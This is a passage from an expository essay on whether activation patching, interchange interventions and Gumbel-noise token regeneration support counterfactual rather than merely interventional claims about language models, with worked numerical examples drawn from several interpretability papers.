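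Some researchers think interpretability can do without such guarantees. In 2025, Neel Nanda and others proposed judging methods by their success on proxy tasks, chosen so that success should mean progress towards a larger goal. By that standard, a vector that reliably makes a model refuse is useful whatever concept it represents. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy supports a wider conclusion only if it rules out explanations that would work on the proxy and fail elsewhere. They point to model edits that stop working when someone paraphrases the prompt, and to probes that fail on unfamiliar kinds of text. This is a good reply to anyone using a method beyond the tested conditions, but if the conditions will stay the same, the interventional result may be all the user needs.

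### Stating the assumptions

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, propose a remedy for identification gaps. They borrow it from econometrics, where authors who claim that a treatment had an effect are expected to state the assumptions under which their data can show it. One such assumption is that treating one person doesn't affect another person's outcome. Lin and Liu name three assumptions behind causal claims from activation patching:

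- Circuit completeness: the patched components account for every causal route to the behaviour.
- Pathway exclusivity: the patch doesn't activate parallel routes that are normally dormant.
- Metric sufficiency: the measurement reflects the causal property that the claim is about.

They illustrate the danger with a 2024 study by Makelov and colleagues. Patching what looked like a known feature's direction changed the model's behaviour as expected, but activating a direction at right angles to it, in the same subspace, produced the same change. So the interventional evidence didn't single out the feature's direction.

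Lin and Liu first audited ten interpretability papers, with one person coding them. None had a section devoted to identification assumptions, although six discussed some assumptions. None included a test that could have falsified an assumption, and three had a partial sensitivity analysis. Five treated a validation metric, such as a patching effect or a score for how faithfully a circuit reproduces the model, as causal support without separating it from the assumptions, and three more did so in part. The other two, which kept them separate, were about how such methods fail. Lin and Liu chose the ten papers deliberately, so the counts don't estimate how common these practices are.

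They then had two people code 30 papers. Again, no paper had a dedicated section, and between 19 and 26 substituted a validation metric for an assumption, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved the coders' disagreements. Under the stricter rule, all six papers on sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into candidate features, made the substitution, but only two of the seven on activation patching did. Lin and Liu suggest that published warnings about misleading patching results have made researchers in that area more careful.

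The larger audit adds less than its size suggests, because the coders saw only titles, abstracts and basic details such as the venue. They couldn't have found an assumptions section in the main text, so the count of 0 out of 30 was close to guaranteed. Agreement was also low. Cohen's kappa, which uses the same scale as Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.26 for disclosure of assumptions and 0.43 for substitution of a metric. Lin and Liu take the disagreement over disclosure as a sign that papers state their assumptions unclearly, but the coding rules could equally have been hard to apply to abstracts. The finding about missing assumptions sections therefore rests mainly on the ten papers.

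The proposal depends less on these counts than on the logic of causal claims. Authors would say in the abstract whether they make a causal claim and how they identify the effect. In the main text they would number their assumptions, justify them, test each core one or say what finding would count against it, and explain how the conclusions change if it fails. Lin and Liu acknowledge that such sections could become boilerplate, and want reviewers to look for real tests. Their three assumptions for patching do not cover random draws, so an author making a claim about one sampled run would have to add an assumption about what stays fixed between the actual run and the imagined one.

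### A patching score as an average over tests

Even with the assumptions stated, a researcher runs only a finite number of tests, and often watches the results as they come in. Stopping when the score looks good makes an ordinary confidence interval too optimistic. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, addresses this by treating the score as an estimate of a population average,

θ = E[ Y(X, I) ], with X drawn from D and I from Π

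where X is an input, I is an intervention, Π is the rule for sampling interventions, and Y is a score between 0 and 1. The researcher has to state D, Π and Y before the number means anything.

For patching, Y is the share of the original behaviour that the patch restores:

Δ = (g_patch − g_corr) / (g_clean − g_corr)

In the name-completion task, g is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. If g is 3 in the clean run, −1 in the corrupted run and 2 in the patched run, the patch recovers three quarters of the difference between the clean and corrupted runs. Asiaee sets recovered fractions below 0 to 0 and those above 1 to 1.

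Asiaee then computes a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that has at least a 95% chance of containing θ at every point in the experiment. The researcher can therefore check the results after each test and stop at any time. The more efficient of two versions works like a series of bets. For each candidate value m of the average, an imaginary gambler starts with one unit of money and bets against m. After n scores B₁, …, Bₙ the gambler has

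K_n(m) = ∏ (1 + λ_t (B_t − m))

where the size of each bet λ_t depends only on earlier scores. If m is the true average, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units. Asiaee therefore excludes any m for which the gambler reaches 20, and the remaining values form the interval. The simpler version uses only the number of tests and the range of possible scores, so its intervals stay wide even when the scores barely vary.

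Asiaee tested circuits of 3 to 13 heads for the name-completion task in GPT-2 Small. Their average recovery was between 0.959 and 0.972. After 2,000 tests, the betting intervals extended about 0.005 on either side of the estimate, against about 0.070 for the simpler method. The betting method needed 357 tests to establish that the 13-head circuit recovers at least 95% of the behaviour, while the simpler method couldn't do so in 2,000.

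The three-head circuit recovered 96.4%, almost as much as the 97.2% for all 13 heads. A high recovery score therefore can't show which set should be called the circuit.

A second experiment shows how much fidelity scores depend on the choice of tests. Asiaee took a small network that classifies handwritten digits and built simplified versions that kept only some of the 512 units in one layer. Each test swapped some of the kept units' values between two images and checked whether the original and simplified networks still gave the same answer. The version that kept the 256 units whose activations varied most agreed with the original network on 99.0% of tests when each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, but on only 68.9% when the chance was 50%. A fidelity score is therefore incomplete without its swap rate.

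The metric also affected measured fidelity. In a separate comparison with a 50% swap rate, fidelity was 0.674 when measured by counting disagreements and 0.578 when based on the difference between the networks' output probabilities, and the intervals didn't overlap. At swap rates of 20% or less, the intervals for the different metrics overlapped.

The method also lets a researcher concentrate on interventions that seem likely to expose failures. It then weights each score by how often the original rule would have chosen that intervention, so the average still applies to the original population. In Asiaee's matched comparisons, however, plain random sampling needed the fewest tests at the median, both to show that a poor explanation falls short and to certify a good one.

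Asiaee says that the method solves a problem of estimation but does not solve identification. It can show that a score is precise without showing that the explanation captures the model's causal structure. Asiaee also treats the network as a causal model whose only exogenous variable is the input, so fixing the input and the intervention fixes the result of the test. The uncertainty in Asiaee's intervals therefore comes entirely from which tests the researcher sampled.

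## The view that patching a deterministic network already answers a counterfactual question

One can argue that patching already answers the counterfactual question about a model's scores. The prompt and the weights fix every activation and score in the forward pass, so rerunning the same prompt with one activation replaced gives exactly the scores that the original run would have had with that activation. This argument doesn't cover replies that depend on chance, because knowing how often a patch changes the reply isn't enough to tell what it would have done to one particular reply.

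Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, states this view for changed prompts. If we ask a model for its favourite colour and then wonder what it would have said had we asked for its favourite food, we can simply ask it that. Beckers writes that everyone agrees this is correct for a deterministic model, which we can get, at least approximately, by setting the temperature to zero. The sampler divides the scores by the temperature before turning them into probabilities. As the temperature approaches zero, all the probability goes to the highest-scoring token, so the output becomes a function of the prompt, Y = f(X).

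Beckers also proves this claim for a structural causal model whose outcome doesn't depend on the exogenous variables. Its counterfactual distribution puts all the probability on f(x\*), the answer to the changed prompt x\*, whatever the answer to the original prompt was. The result covers whole outputs as well as single tokens. But Beckers doesn't consider interventions on the model's internals, so the proof doesn't directly cover patching.

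The definitions in *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) treat a neural network as a causal model without probabilities. The input variables take the place of exogenous ones, and a footnote mentions that some other authors call them exogenous. If the network has no loops, the equations have exactly one solution after an intervention on a neuron. The paper describes this solution as what "would have occurred" under the intervention. The argument that patching answers a counterfactual question comes from applying Beckers's reasoning to these definitions.

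### The argument step by step

1. A model's scores are a fixed function of its prompt and weights.
2. The researcher has both, so there is nothing left to infer in the abduction step.
3. Patching replaces the equation for one activation with a constant, which is the action step.
4. The rest of the network then computes its values from the same prompt with the same weights, which is the prediction step.

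We can also show this in symbols. Let x be the prompt, y₀ the original outcome, h̃ the value the researcher gives to activation h, and u the exogenous variables, which don't depend on the prompt. F(x, h̃, u) is the outcome that the equations give after the patch. For this prompt, the interventional probability of an outcome y is

P(Y = y | do(h := h̃), x) = Σ_u P(u) · 1[F(x, h̃, u) = y]

where 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. The counterfactual probability is

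P(Y_h̃ = y | x, y₀) = Σ_u P(u | x, y₀) · 1[F(x, h̃, u) = y]

The two formulas differ only in how they weight the values of u. That difference separated the 25% from the 2.2% in the medical example. If the outcome doesn't depend on u, however, the bracket has the same value throughout the sum. The weights add up to 1 in both cases, so

P(Y = y | do(h := h̃), x) = P(Y_h̃ = y | x, y₀) = 1[F(x, h̃) = y]

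The two probabilities are therefore equal, and each is 0 or 1. This is the same kind of exception to the Causal Hierarchy Theorem as the coin that Y copies, because no randomness comes between cause and effect.

The equality holds when the prompt is known. Many prompts could lead a model to answer "Paris", so if a researcher knew only the answer, the abduction step would require working out how likely each prompt is. Interpretability researchers usually choose the prompts themselves, so they don't have this problem.

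### The Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum

In their Eiffel Tower example, Joshi and colleagues ask what the model would have written instead of "Paris" if its layer 5 activation had come from the Colosseum prompt. They say a third-rung answer would justify the claim that the model would have output "Rome" in this forward pass.

According to the determinism argument, a researcher can get this answer with three runs. The first is the original run on the Eiffel Tower prompt. In the second, the researcher runs the model on the Colosseum prompt and saves the layer 5 activation. In the third, the researcher runs the Eiffel Tower prompt again, replacing its layer 5 activation with the saved one. If "Rome" has the highest score in the third run, it would also have had the highest score in the first run if that run had used the saved activation.

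Joshi and colleagues' notation makes it possible to check what this involves. They write the layers of a network as

a⁰ = x, aˡ = f_l(aˡ⁻¹), y = a^L

so each layer's activation depends only on the one before. Suppose the patch replaces the whole of layer 5, at every token, and ignore the complication that the two prompts may contain different numbers of tokens. The output is then

y_patched = f_L(… f₆(a⁵ from the Colosseum prompt) …)

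which is also the formula for the output of the Colosseum run. Every trace of the Eiffel Tower prompt has gone. If the model answers "Rome" to the Colosseum prompt, it must answer "Rome" after this patch, and the same would be true of a patch at layer 2 or layer 20. The counterfactual claim is exactly right but says nothing special about layer 5.

A more informative experiment patches only part of the layer, such as the activation at one token. Later layers then combine the patched value with unpatched activations that still carry information about the Eiffel Tower. The output could be "Rome", "Paris" or something else, and one has to run the experiment to find out. But the output is as definite as in the first case, because the calculation is deterministic.

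Joshi and colleagues add that even a third-rung answer wouldn't show that layer 5 encodes location, or that the result extends to other prompts. The determinism argument is consistent with both points because it concerns only what one set of activations would have led to in one run.

### Is a structural model missing?

Joshi and colleagues object that patching skips abduction and lacks a structural causal model. Abduction is hard with a patient because some of the relevant facts are unknown and may be impossible to recover. But a researcher who has the prompt and the weights can recompute any activation they didn't record. Geiger and colleagues similarly point out that researchers can precisely measure and change every low-level variable of a neural network, unlike those of the weather, brains or economies.

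The reply to the second objection is that the network's computation graph, the full set of operations that turn a prompt into scores, is already a structural causal model of the activations. Joshi and colleagues' own layer equations compute each variable from its causes, with no noise term. A researcher with an open model can read the mechanism in the code, unlike the experimenter with the switch and the coin.

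I think this reply succeeds for claims about activations but doesn't fully satisfy Joshi and colleagues, who want a model of how latent variables interact. If those variables are concepts such as location, the code doesn't supply such a model. It gives the equations for millions of numbers without identifying which of them, if any, stand for a location. Patching therefore supports claims such as "had these numbers been different, the scores would have been these", but it doesn't by itself establish that the numbers stand for a concept.

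The same distinction helps with coupling through the residual stream, which Joshi and colleagues mention as a possible exception. The residual stream is a running total that each transformer layer adds its output to and later layers read from. They ask what information about exogenous variables would be needed to give patching a counterfactual meaning here. For the scores, the determinism argument implies that nothing beyond the prompt is needed, since the stream is a fixed function of the prompt. But the researcher does have to say what they replaced, because overwriting the stream after layer 5 also removes what layers 1 to 4 contributed, whereas replacing only the output of layer 5 leaves those contributions in place. These are different counterfactual questions, each with a definite answer.

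Claims that a component was necessary raise a similar issue. Joshi and colleagues treat "without this component, the output for this prompt would have been different" as a third-rung claim, and write it as

y_{h_S ← 0}(x₀) ≠ y(x₀)

where S is the component and x₀ the prompt. In a deterministic network, a single extra run with the component set to zero shows whether this is true. However, "without this component" could also mean giving the component its average value or its value on another prompt, and these can lead to different outputs. The claim has a definite answer only once the researcher has named the replacement.

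*Comparing Across Possible Worlds* also classes patching between a clean and a corrupted run as counterfactual, but its reason is that patching compares two worlds, not that networks are deterministic. The post lists determinism as a difficulty for causal models of neural networks. A causal graph implies that some variables carry no information about each other once we know certain others, and the rule for reading these independences off the graph is called d-separation. Determinism adds independences that the graph doesn't imply. Suppose B copies A, and C depends on B. Once we know A, learning B gives us no new information about C, even though the graph has an arrow from B to C. A researcher who infers a network's graph from recorded activations could therefore get it wrong. This doesn't undermine the argument about patching, because there the researcher takes the graph from the program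 instead of inferring it.

### Interchange interventions

The most systematic use of patching between runs comes from research on causal abstraction, which studies when a simple algorithm faithfully describes a complicated network. Geiger and colleagues' central tool is the interchange intervention, in which the researcher runs the network on a base input but fixes some of its variables to the values they have when the network runs on a different input, the source. They note that researchers use "activation patching" inconsistently, sometimes for this operation alone and sometimes for ablations and other edits as well, and they suggest keeping "activation patch" as the broad term.

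Geiger and colleagues' worked example is a task with four shapes, each a triangle, a square or a pentagon. The answer is "true" if the first two shapes match and the last two match, or if neither pair matches. An obvious algorithm computes whether the first pair matches (Y₁), whether the second pair matches (Y₂), and whether Y₁ and Y₂ agree. The researchers set the weights of a small neural network by hand so that four neurons in its first hidden layer correspond to Y₁ and another four to Y₂.

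In the base input (pentagon, pentagon, triangle, square), the first pair matches and the second doesn't, so the answer is "false". In the source input (square, pentagon, triangle, triangle), only the second pair matches. If the algorithm correctly describes the network, patching the four neurons for Y₂ from the source run into the base run should make the network answer "true", as if both pairs matched, and it does. Geiger and colleagues say that the network and the algorithm have "the same counterfactual behavior".

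They checked this for every case. There are 3⁴ = 81 possible inputs, 81² = 6,561 combinations of a base and a source, and 81³ = 531,441 combinations of a base and two sources, one for each set of neurons. The network and the algorithm agreed throughout. For larger networks, this is usually impossible, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of tests on which the network and the algorithm give the same output:

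IIA = E[ 1[network's output after the swap = algorithm's output after the swap] ]

The expectation is over a distribution of interventions that the researcher chooses.

### Distributed alignment search

In the handmade network, separate neurons hold Y₁ and Y₂. In trained networks, a variable is often spread over many neurons that also carry other information, so swapping whole neurons changes too much or too little.

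Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network that computes whether two bits, x₁ and x₂, are both 1. Its two hidden neurons hold the bits in a coordinate system tilted by 20 degrees:

y₁ = 0.94x₁ + 0.34x₂

y₂ = −0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

Suppose the base input is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 0). We want to know what the network would have output if it had used the source value of x₁ and the base value of x₂. Both bits would be 1, so the output should be 1. The hidden values are (0.34, 0.94) in the base run and (0.94, −0.34) in the source run. If we copy only the first neuron's value from the source run into the base run, we get (0.94, 0.94), which no input produces. The network outputs 1 only if a weighted sum of the hidden values equals 2. Here the sum is about 1.77, so the output is 0.

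Suppose we instead rotate both sets of hidden values by 20 degrees so that the coordinates line up with the bits, copy the first coordinate, and rotate back. The hidden values become (1.28, 0.60), the same values the network computes for the input (1, 1), and the output is 1. Geiger and colleagues call this a distributed interchange intervention.

Researchers rarely know the right rotation in advance. Distributed alignment search, or DAS, learns it from examples. The researcher proposes an algorithm and assigns each of its variables a number of coordinates in the rotated space. For many base and source inputs, DAS swaps those coordinates in the network and the corresponding variables in the algorithm, then adjusts the rotation to bring the two outputs closer together, without changing the network's weights. Geiger and colleagues describe an earlier study in which DAS worked on a network trained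 on the shape task, although the network's weights didn't show whether it used the algorithm.

Joshi and colleagues place interchange interventions and DAS on the second rung. They accept that counterfactual reasoning motivates these methods, but argue that the methods test a regularity across pairs of inputs without performing abduction, and don't justify the choice of which exogenous quantities to hold fixed for an individual case.

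They are right that interchange intervention accuracy is an average over pairs. If the accuracy is 0.92, as in an example in the instructions for their audit, someone who knows only that figure can't tell whether a given pair is among the 92% or the 8%, and so can't say what the network would have done in that case. The exhaustive check of the shape task is an exception, because 100% accuracy over all possible tests covers each one.

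Their point about exogenous quantities is weaker. In each test, the researcher fixes the base input and specifies the source input and the variables to swap. If the network is deterministic, there is nothing else to hold fixed. Each test therefore answers a counterfactual question about the activations in one run, and the accuracy summarises many such answers.

### What an average loses

Signed averages lose even more information, because effects in opposite directions cancel. Suppose a model at temperature zero answers A to 50 prompts and B to another 50. If patching one component changes 20 answers from A to B and another 20 from B to A, the average signed effect is zero even though 40 answers changed.

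| | Answer is A with the patch | Answer is B with the patch | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer is A without the patch | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Answer is B without the patch | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The model answers A half the time with or without the patch, but for 40 of the prompts the answer would have been different with the patch. Joshi and colleagues' formula for what a patching study establishes compares the average output distribution with and without the patch. The two are identical here, so by that test the component has no effect.

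Many other patches would produce the same totals, including one that never changed an answer and one that changed all 100. The problem resembles that of the switch and the coin, except that the experimenter there could never see the same toss with the switch in both positions. The researcher who patched the model has seen both answers to every prompt, so the information is missing only because the researcher reported just the totals.

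In this example, if we know only that the model answered A, there is a 40% chance (20 in 50) that the patch would have changed the answer. If we also know which of the 50 prompts the model received, we can look up whether the patch changed the answer.

Researchers can avoid much of this loss by reporting how many answers changed in each direction, or the average absolute change. Geiger and colleagues' framework leaves the choice of summary open. They mention an earlier proposal that uses the largest discrepancy over all interventions instead of the average, so that many successes can't hide a single bad failure.

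Averages are still useful, because knowing what a patch did to each of 100 prompts doesn't tell us what it would do to the next one. To estimate that, a researcher needs a sample that represents the prompts they care about, and a margin of error. A patching experiment can therefore provide evidence for counterfactual claims about the prompts it tested and for interventional claims about a wider population. Joshi and colleagues ask for tasks on which interventional and counterfactual answers provably differ, and the 100 prompts are such a task if the interventional answer is an average. If it is about the scores for a single known prompt, the two answers can't differ unless something in the calculation is random.

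### Where determinism fails

Sometimes the researcher adds the randomness. In causal tracing, Meng and colleagues corrupt a prompt's subject with noise and then restore one internal state. The noise is an exogenous variable, so to find out what restoring the state would have done in a particular corrupted run, the researcher must reuse that run's noise, as Meng and colleagues did.

Suppose that with one draw of the noise, restoring the state raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.10 to 0.30. With a second draw, it raises the probability from 0.40 to 0.60. The effect is 0.20 in both cases. But if the researcher compares a corrupted run that used the second draw with a restored run that used the first, the probability appears to fall from 0.40 to 0.30. Such mismatches cancel over many draws, so the average effect is still 0.20. Drawing new noise for each run therefore gives a valid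 interventional estimate but the wrong answer about the single case. Because the researcher generates the noise, they can avoid this error by saving it and using it in both runs.

Numerical variation is harder to control, which is why Beckers's qualification that temperature zero makes a model deterministic "at least approximately" matters. Computers store most numbers to a limited precision, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 is 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) is 0.6. A language model adds many numbers in parallel, and the order can vary with the hardware, the software and the other requests the server is handling. Two runs on the same prompt can therefore produce slightly different scores.

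A tiny difference usually doesn't matter, but when two tokens have almost the same score, it can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the text may then diverge. If this happens between the original run and the patched run, a researcher could mistake it for an effect of the patch.

In effect, the order of the additions is an unrecorded exogenous variable. A researcher can try to hold it constant by running both versions on the same machine with the same settings and grouping of requests. They can also measure how much it matters by repeating the original run without any patch. If repeated runs never move any score by more than δ, then a token that leads the runner-up by more than 2δ after the patch would still have come first despite the numerical variation, so the counterfactual claim holds for that token. When the lead is smaller, a single patched run isn't enough to show what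 the model would have written.

The view fails most importantly when the model samples at a temperature above zero, because people ordinarily use language models this way. The patch still has an exact effect on the probabilities. It might raise the probability of "Rome" from 0.01 to 0.70 in the Eiffel Tower run. But whether the model would have written "Rome" on that occasion also depends on the random draw, and on whether the patched run uses the same draw.

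## The view that sampled text needs the same random draws

Suppose a model writes "The doctor said he was tired". A researcher steers the model towards feminine pronouns and reruns the prompt, and it writes "The doctor asked for more tests". Either the steering or the new random draws could explain the difference. Ravfogel and colleagues argue that a fresh run like this can answer only an interventional question. To find out how the first sentence would have read under steering, the researcher has to run the steered model with the original random draws.

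Many studies generate text after an intervention by always taking the most probable token, which removes the randomness. Ravfogel and colleagues point out that the resulting text still isn't a counterfactual version of a sentence that the model sampled earlier.

### Gumbel noise for one token

To reuse the draws, a researcher needs a rule that connects them to tokens. Ravfogel and colleagues use the Gumbel-max trick. The sampler adds a random number U(w) to the score ℓ(w) of every token w, and picks the token with the largest total:

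token = the w that maximises ℓ(w) + U(w)

Each U(w) is an independent draw from the Gumbel distribution. A computer can produce one by drawing r uniformly between 0 and 1 and calculating −log(−log r).

With this noise, each token wins with exactly its softmax probability. This is easy to check for two tokens, w and v. Token w wins if U(v) − U(w) is smaller than ℓ(w) − ℓ(v). The difference between two independent Gumbel variables is below x with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), so w wins with probability

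1 / (1 + exp(ℓ(v) − ℓ(w))) = exp ℓ(w) / (exp ℓ(w) + exp ℓ(v))

which is the softmax formula. The trick therefore leaves the model's ordinary behaviour unchanged, and the U(w) serve as the exogenous variables.

### "He" or "she"

Suppose the next token can only be "he" or "she". Steering changes the probability of "he" from 0.7 to 0.4 and the probability of "she" from 0.3 to 0.6. The logarithms of these probabilities can serve as scores, because adding the same constant to every score does not change the probabilities. Steering then changes the score of "he" from −0.36 to −0.92 and the score of "she" from −1.20 to −0.51.

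The unsteered model has written "he", and nobody saved the noise. Pearl's three steps then go as follows:

1. Abduction: draw noise that is compatible with "he" having won. Ravfogel and colleagues first draw the winning total from a Gumbel distribution shifted by log Σ exp ℓ(w), which is 0 here. They then draw the losing total from a Gumbel distribution shifted by the score of "she", keeping only values below the winning total. Suppose the totals are 0.50 and −0.40. Subtracting the scores gives noise of 0.86 for "he" and 0.80 for "she".
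2. Action: replace the scores with −0.92 and −0.51.
3. Prediction: add the same noise to the new scores. The totals are −0.06 for "he" and 0.29 for "she", so the steered model would have written "she".

A different noise draw in the abduction step can give a different answer. If the original total for "she" had been −1.50, its noise would have been −0.30 and its new total −0.81, so "he" would have stayed. Knowing that "he" was sampled narrows down the noise but doesn't determine it, so the answer is a probability.

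We can calculate this probability because the noise affects the choice only through D, the noise for "he" minus the noise for "she". The unsteered model writes "he" if D is above −0.85, and the steered model writes "he" if D is above 0.41.

| D | Share of draws | Before steering | After steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below −0.85 | 30% | she | she |
| −0.85 to 0.41 | 30% | he | she |
| Above 0.41 | 40% | he | he |

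An observed "she" therefore always stays. An observed "he" stays with probability 0.4 / 0.7, or 4/7. Overall, steering changes 30% of the outputs.

If the researcher instead compares each original token with one from an independent run of the steered model, the two differ with probability 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.54. This overstates what steering changed, because two independent runs would differ 42% of the time even if steering had no effect, while two runs with the same noise would never differ. But the steered model writes "he" 40% of the time whether or not the runs share noise, so a researcher who only wants to know that rate doesn't need shared noise.

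### Whole texts, and saving the draws

In a longer text, each position has separate noise for every token in the vocabulary. Ravfogel and colleagues infer this noise one position at a time and then generate a new text with the edited model. If the new text is longer than the original, they draw fresh noise for the extra positions.

The noise is tied to a position in the text, regardless of which word appears there. If the edited model inserts an extra word, the noise originally used to sample a verb may now be used to sample the noun before it. Shared noise therefore tends to keep two texts alike only until their words no longer line up, after which the original noise is largely unrelated to the original wording.

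Researchers who generate the text themselves don't have to infer the noise. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, save the state of the random number generator for each token and recreate the noise from it later. In PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library, this takes 16 whole numbers per generated token, while saving the noise itself would take one number for every token in the vocabulary. Reusing the noise gives a single counterfactual text instead of a range of possible ones. Restarting with the same random seed doesn't achieve this when regeneration begins partway through a text, because the first regenerated token would get the random numbers originally used for the first token of the text.

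Chatzi and colleagues change words in the model's output, whereas Ravfogel and colleagues mostly edit the model. In one example, Llama 3 8B-Instruct wrote a story about Captain Lyra, who finds a magical island and ends up alone. The researchers changed her name to Maeve in the first sentence and regenerated the rest. With fresh draws, the story departed from the original within a few words of the second sentence. With the original draws, it matched word for word until the captain found the island, but then she was reunited with a lost love. Because the draws were the same, only the name could have caused this happier ending. When they instead deleted the word "trusty" from the description of her ship, nothing else changed until the last few words.

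They repeated the comparison with two models and 2,000 user prompts, replacing one token in the first half of each reply and, separately, one in the second half. The regenerated text was closer to the original with saved random draws than with fresh ones, across a range of sampling settings.

Saved draws can also reveal effects that don't show up in group comparisons. Chatzi and colleagues had the same Llama model invent census records, changed the sex of each of 114 fictional people, and regenerated what followed with the saved draws. Men and women had the same median income in the original records, but income would have stayed the same or fallen for most of the men had they been women, and stayed the same or risen for most of the women had they been men.

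### How surgical are common edits?

Ravfogel and colleagues used inferred noise to find out whether edits that researchers intend to be narrow also change unrelated text. They compared GPT2-XL and LLaMA3-8b with six edited versions:

| Edit | Model | Intended effect |
|---|---|---|
| MEMIT, a successor to ROME that changes weights | GPT2-XL | Move the Louvre from Paris to Rome |
| MEMIT | GPT2-XL | Move koalas from Australia to New Zealand |
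| MiMiC steering | GPT2-XL and LLaMA3-8b | Make representations of men's biographies resemble those of women's |
| Honest Llama steering | LLaMA3-8b | Make answers more truthful |
| Instruction tuning | LLaMA3-8b | Make the model follow instructions |

They also tried MEMIT on LLaMA3-8b but couldn't get the edits to work.

For each pair of models, they took the first five words of 500 random Wikipedia sentences and had the original model continue them for up to 25 tokens. They inferred the noise behind each continuation and reused it to generate a counterfactual with the edited model. The prompts had little to do with the edits, so a precise edit should have left most continuations unchanged. They measured the change by normalised edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into the other, adjusted for length.

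MEMIT was the most precise, with an edit distance of 10–15%. Steering and instruction tuning changed more. Ravfogel and colleagues print five randomly chosen continuations for each edited model, which illustrate the side effects. The koala edit left four of the five unchanged, but in the fifth it moved the home of a species called *Naarda plenirena* from Mexico and Central America to Switzerland and Italy. Gender steering changed all five of GPT2-XL's continuations. In one, the source of the pressure on the Belfast Agreement changed from the Irish government and Brussels to the Irish and British governments.

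The original model described one athlete as a weightlifter. After instruction tuning, it described the athlete as a squash player, which Ravfogel and colleagues count as correcting an error. The original model also described an academic as a director of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, and the tuned model replaced this with another false description, that the academic was a politician.

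The intended effect was hard to see in some examples. For a separate sample, the researchers applied gender steering to biographies of professors. None of the five printed counterfactuals introduces a feminine pronoun, and one changes "she" to "he". But the steering changed where some of the professors worked and what they studied.

Small differences early in a text grow as it continues, so a large distance between two texts doesn't mean that the edit made a large change to the model. The name of the Honest Llama release that Ravfogel and colleagues used suggests that it was built on the instruction-tuned LLaMA3. If they compared it with the base version, part of the measured difference comes from instruction tuning rather than steering.

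### Sentences about the Louvre

In a second experiment, Ravfogel and colleagues looked at text that the edit was supposed to change. They prompted GPT2-XL with phrases such as "I visited the Louvre, which is located in" and kept the 75 sentences that mentioned both Paris and the Louvre. They then used the MEMIT-edited model to generate a counterfactual for each sentence. The Louvre was in Rome in 54.6% of the counterfactuals and still in Paris in 45.4%.

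Even the successful edits changed more than the city. In one original sentence, Bernard le Gendre established the Louvre in Paris in 1308. In the counterfactual, Pope Hadrian established it in Rome in 1108. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that the edit has side effects or that the model associates each city with particular continuations. If the associations are responsible, the new founder may be what the model would naturally write about a Louvre in Rome. Whether the change then counts as a side effect depends on what one expects an ideal edit to leave unchanged.

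The 45.4% is not the rate at which the edited model places the Louvre in Paris, because all 75 original sentences mention Paris. The noise behind them tended to favour "Paris", and reusing that noise favours "Paris" again. In the same way, 57% of the "he" outputs stay "he" after steering, although the steered model writes "he" only 40% of the time. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) describes this as a general property of the method, in which conditioning on the observed token always increases its counterfactual probability. Three of the 13 prompts also name Paris, for example "Paris is home to museums such as", so the prompt may be why some of the sentences kept Paris.

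### Other noise, other counterfactuals

The main objection to the method is that the model's probabilities don't require Gumbel noise. This is the problem of the switch and the coin again, since samplers that agree on every probability can disagree about a single case. One sampler from the first section draws one random number and lists the more probable token first. Applied to the "he" and "she" example with the same random number before and after steering, it gives very different results:

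| Runs compared | Observed "he" stays | Observed "she" stays | Outputs that change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same Gumbel noise | 57% | 100% | 30% |
| Same random number, more probable token first | 14% | 0% | 90% |
| Independent runs | 40% | 60% | 54% |

All three rows have one set of probabilities before steering and another after it. These probabilities are compatible with any share of changed outputs from 30% to 90%, and the Gumbel method gives the smallest share, 30%.

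Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, proposed a principle for choosing between such mechanisms. They were interested in medicine, and wanted to know which patients who died under their doctors' decisions might have lived under a computer's treatment policy. Their principle, counterfactual stability, says that an outcome should change only to one that has become relatively more likely. Let p be the probabilities before the intervention and p′ those after it. If the observed outcome was i, and

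p′ᵢ / pᵢ ≥ p′ⱼ / pⱼ

then the counterfactual outcome can't be j.

In Oberst and Sontag's example, four outcomes have probabilities 0.25, 0.25, 0.3 and 0.2, which an intervention changes to 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. Outcome 2 occurred. A sampler that uses a single random number and lists the outcomes in the order 1, 2, 3, 4 gives outcome 3 as the counterfactual. If it lists them in the order 1, 2, 4, 3, the counterfactual is outcome 4. They find outcome 3 unintuitive because its probability fell while that of outcome 2 stayed the same, and stability rules it out.

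The Gumbel mechanism is provably stable. Because the noise stays the same, another outcome can replace the observed one only if its score has risen relative to the observed outcome's. In the four-outcome example, the mechanism keeps outcome 2 with probability 0.77 and otherwise changes it to outcome 4.

With only two possible outcomes, stability alone determines the counterfactual. Any stable sampler always keeps "she" and keeps "he" with probability 4/7, whether or not it uses Gumbel noise. With more outcomes, several stable mechanisms exist and can give different counterfactuals, and Oberst and Sontag stress that no data can test the choice between them. They used their counterfactuals to pick out cases for doctors to review, which doesn't require each counterfactual to be true. In a simulation, this helped show that a treatment policy that looked good was ignoring dangerously low glucose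 levels.

Chatzi and colleagues cite Haugh and Singal, who argue that stability is appropriate only for some applications and sometimes allows the kind of counterfactual it was meant to exclude. Beckers objects that stability biases the answers towards text close to the original.

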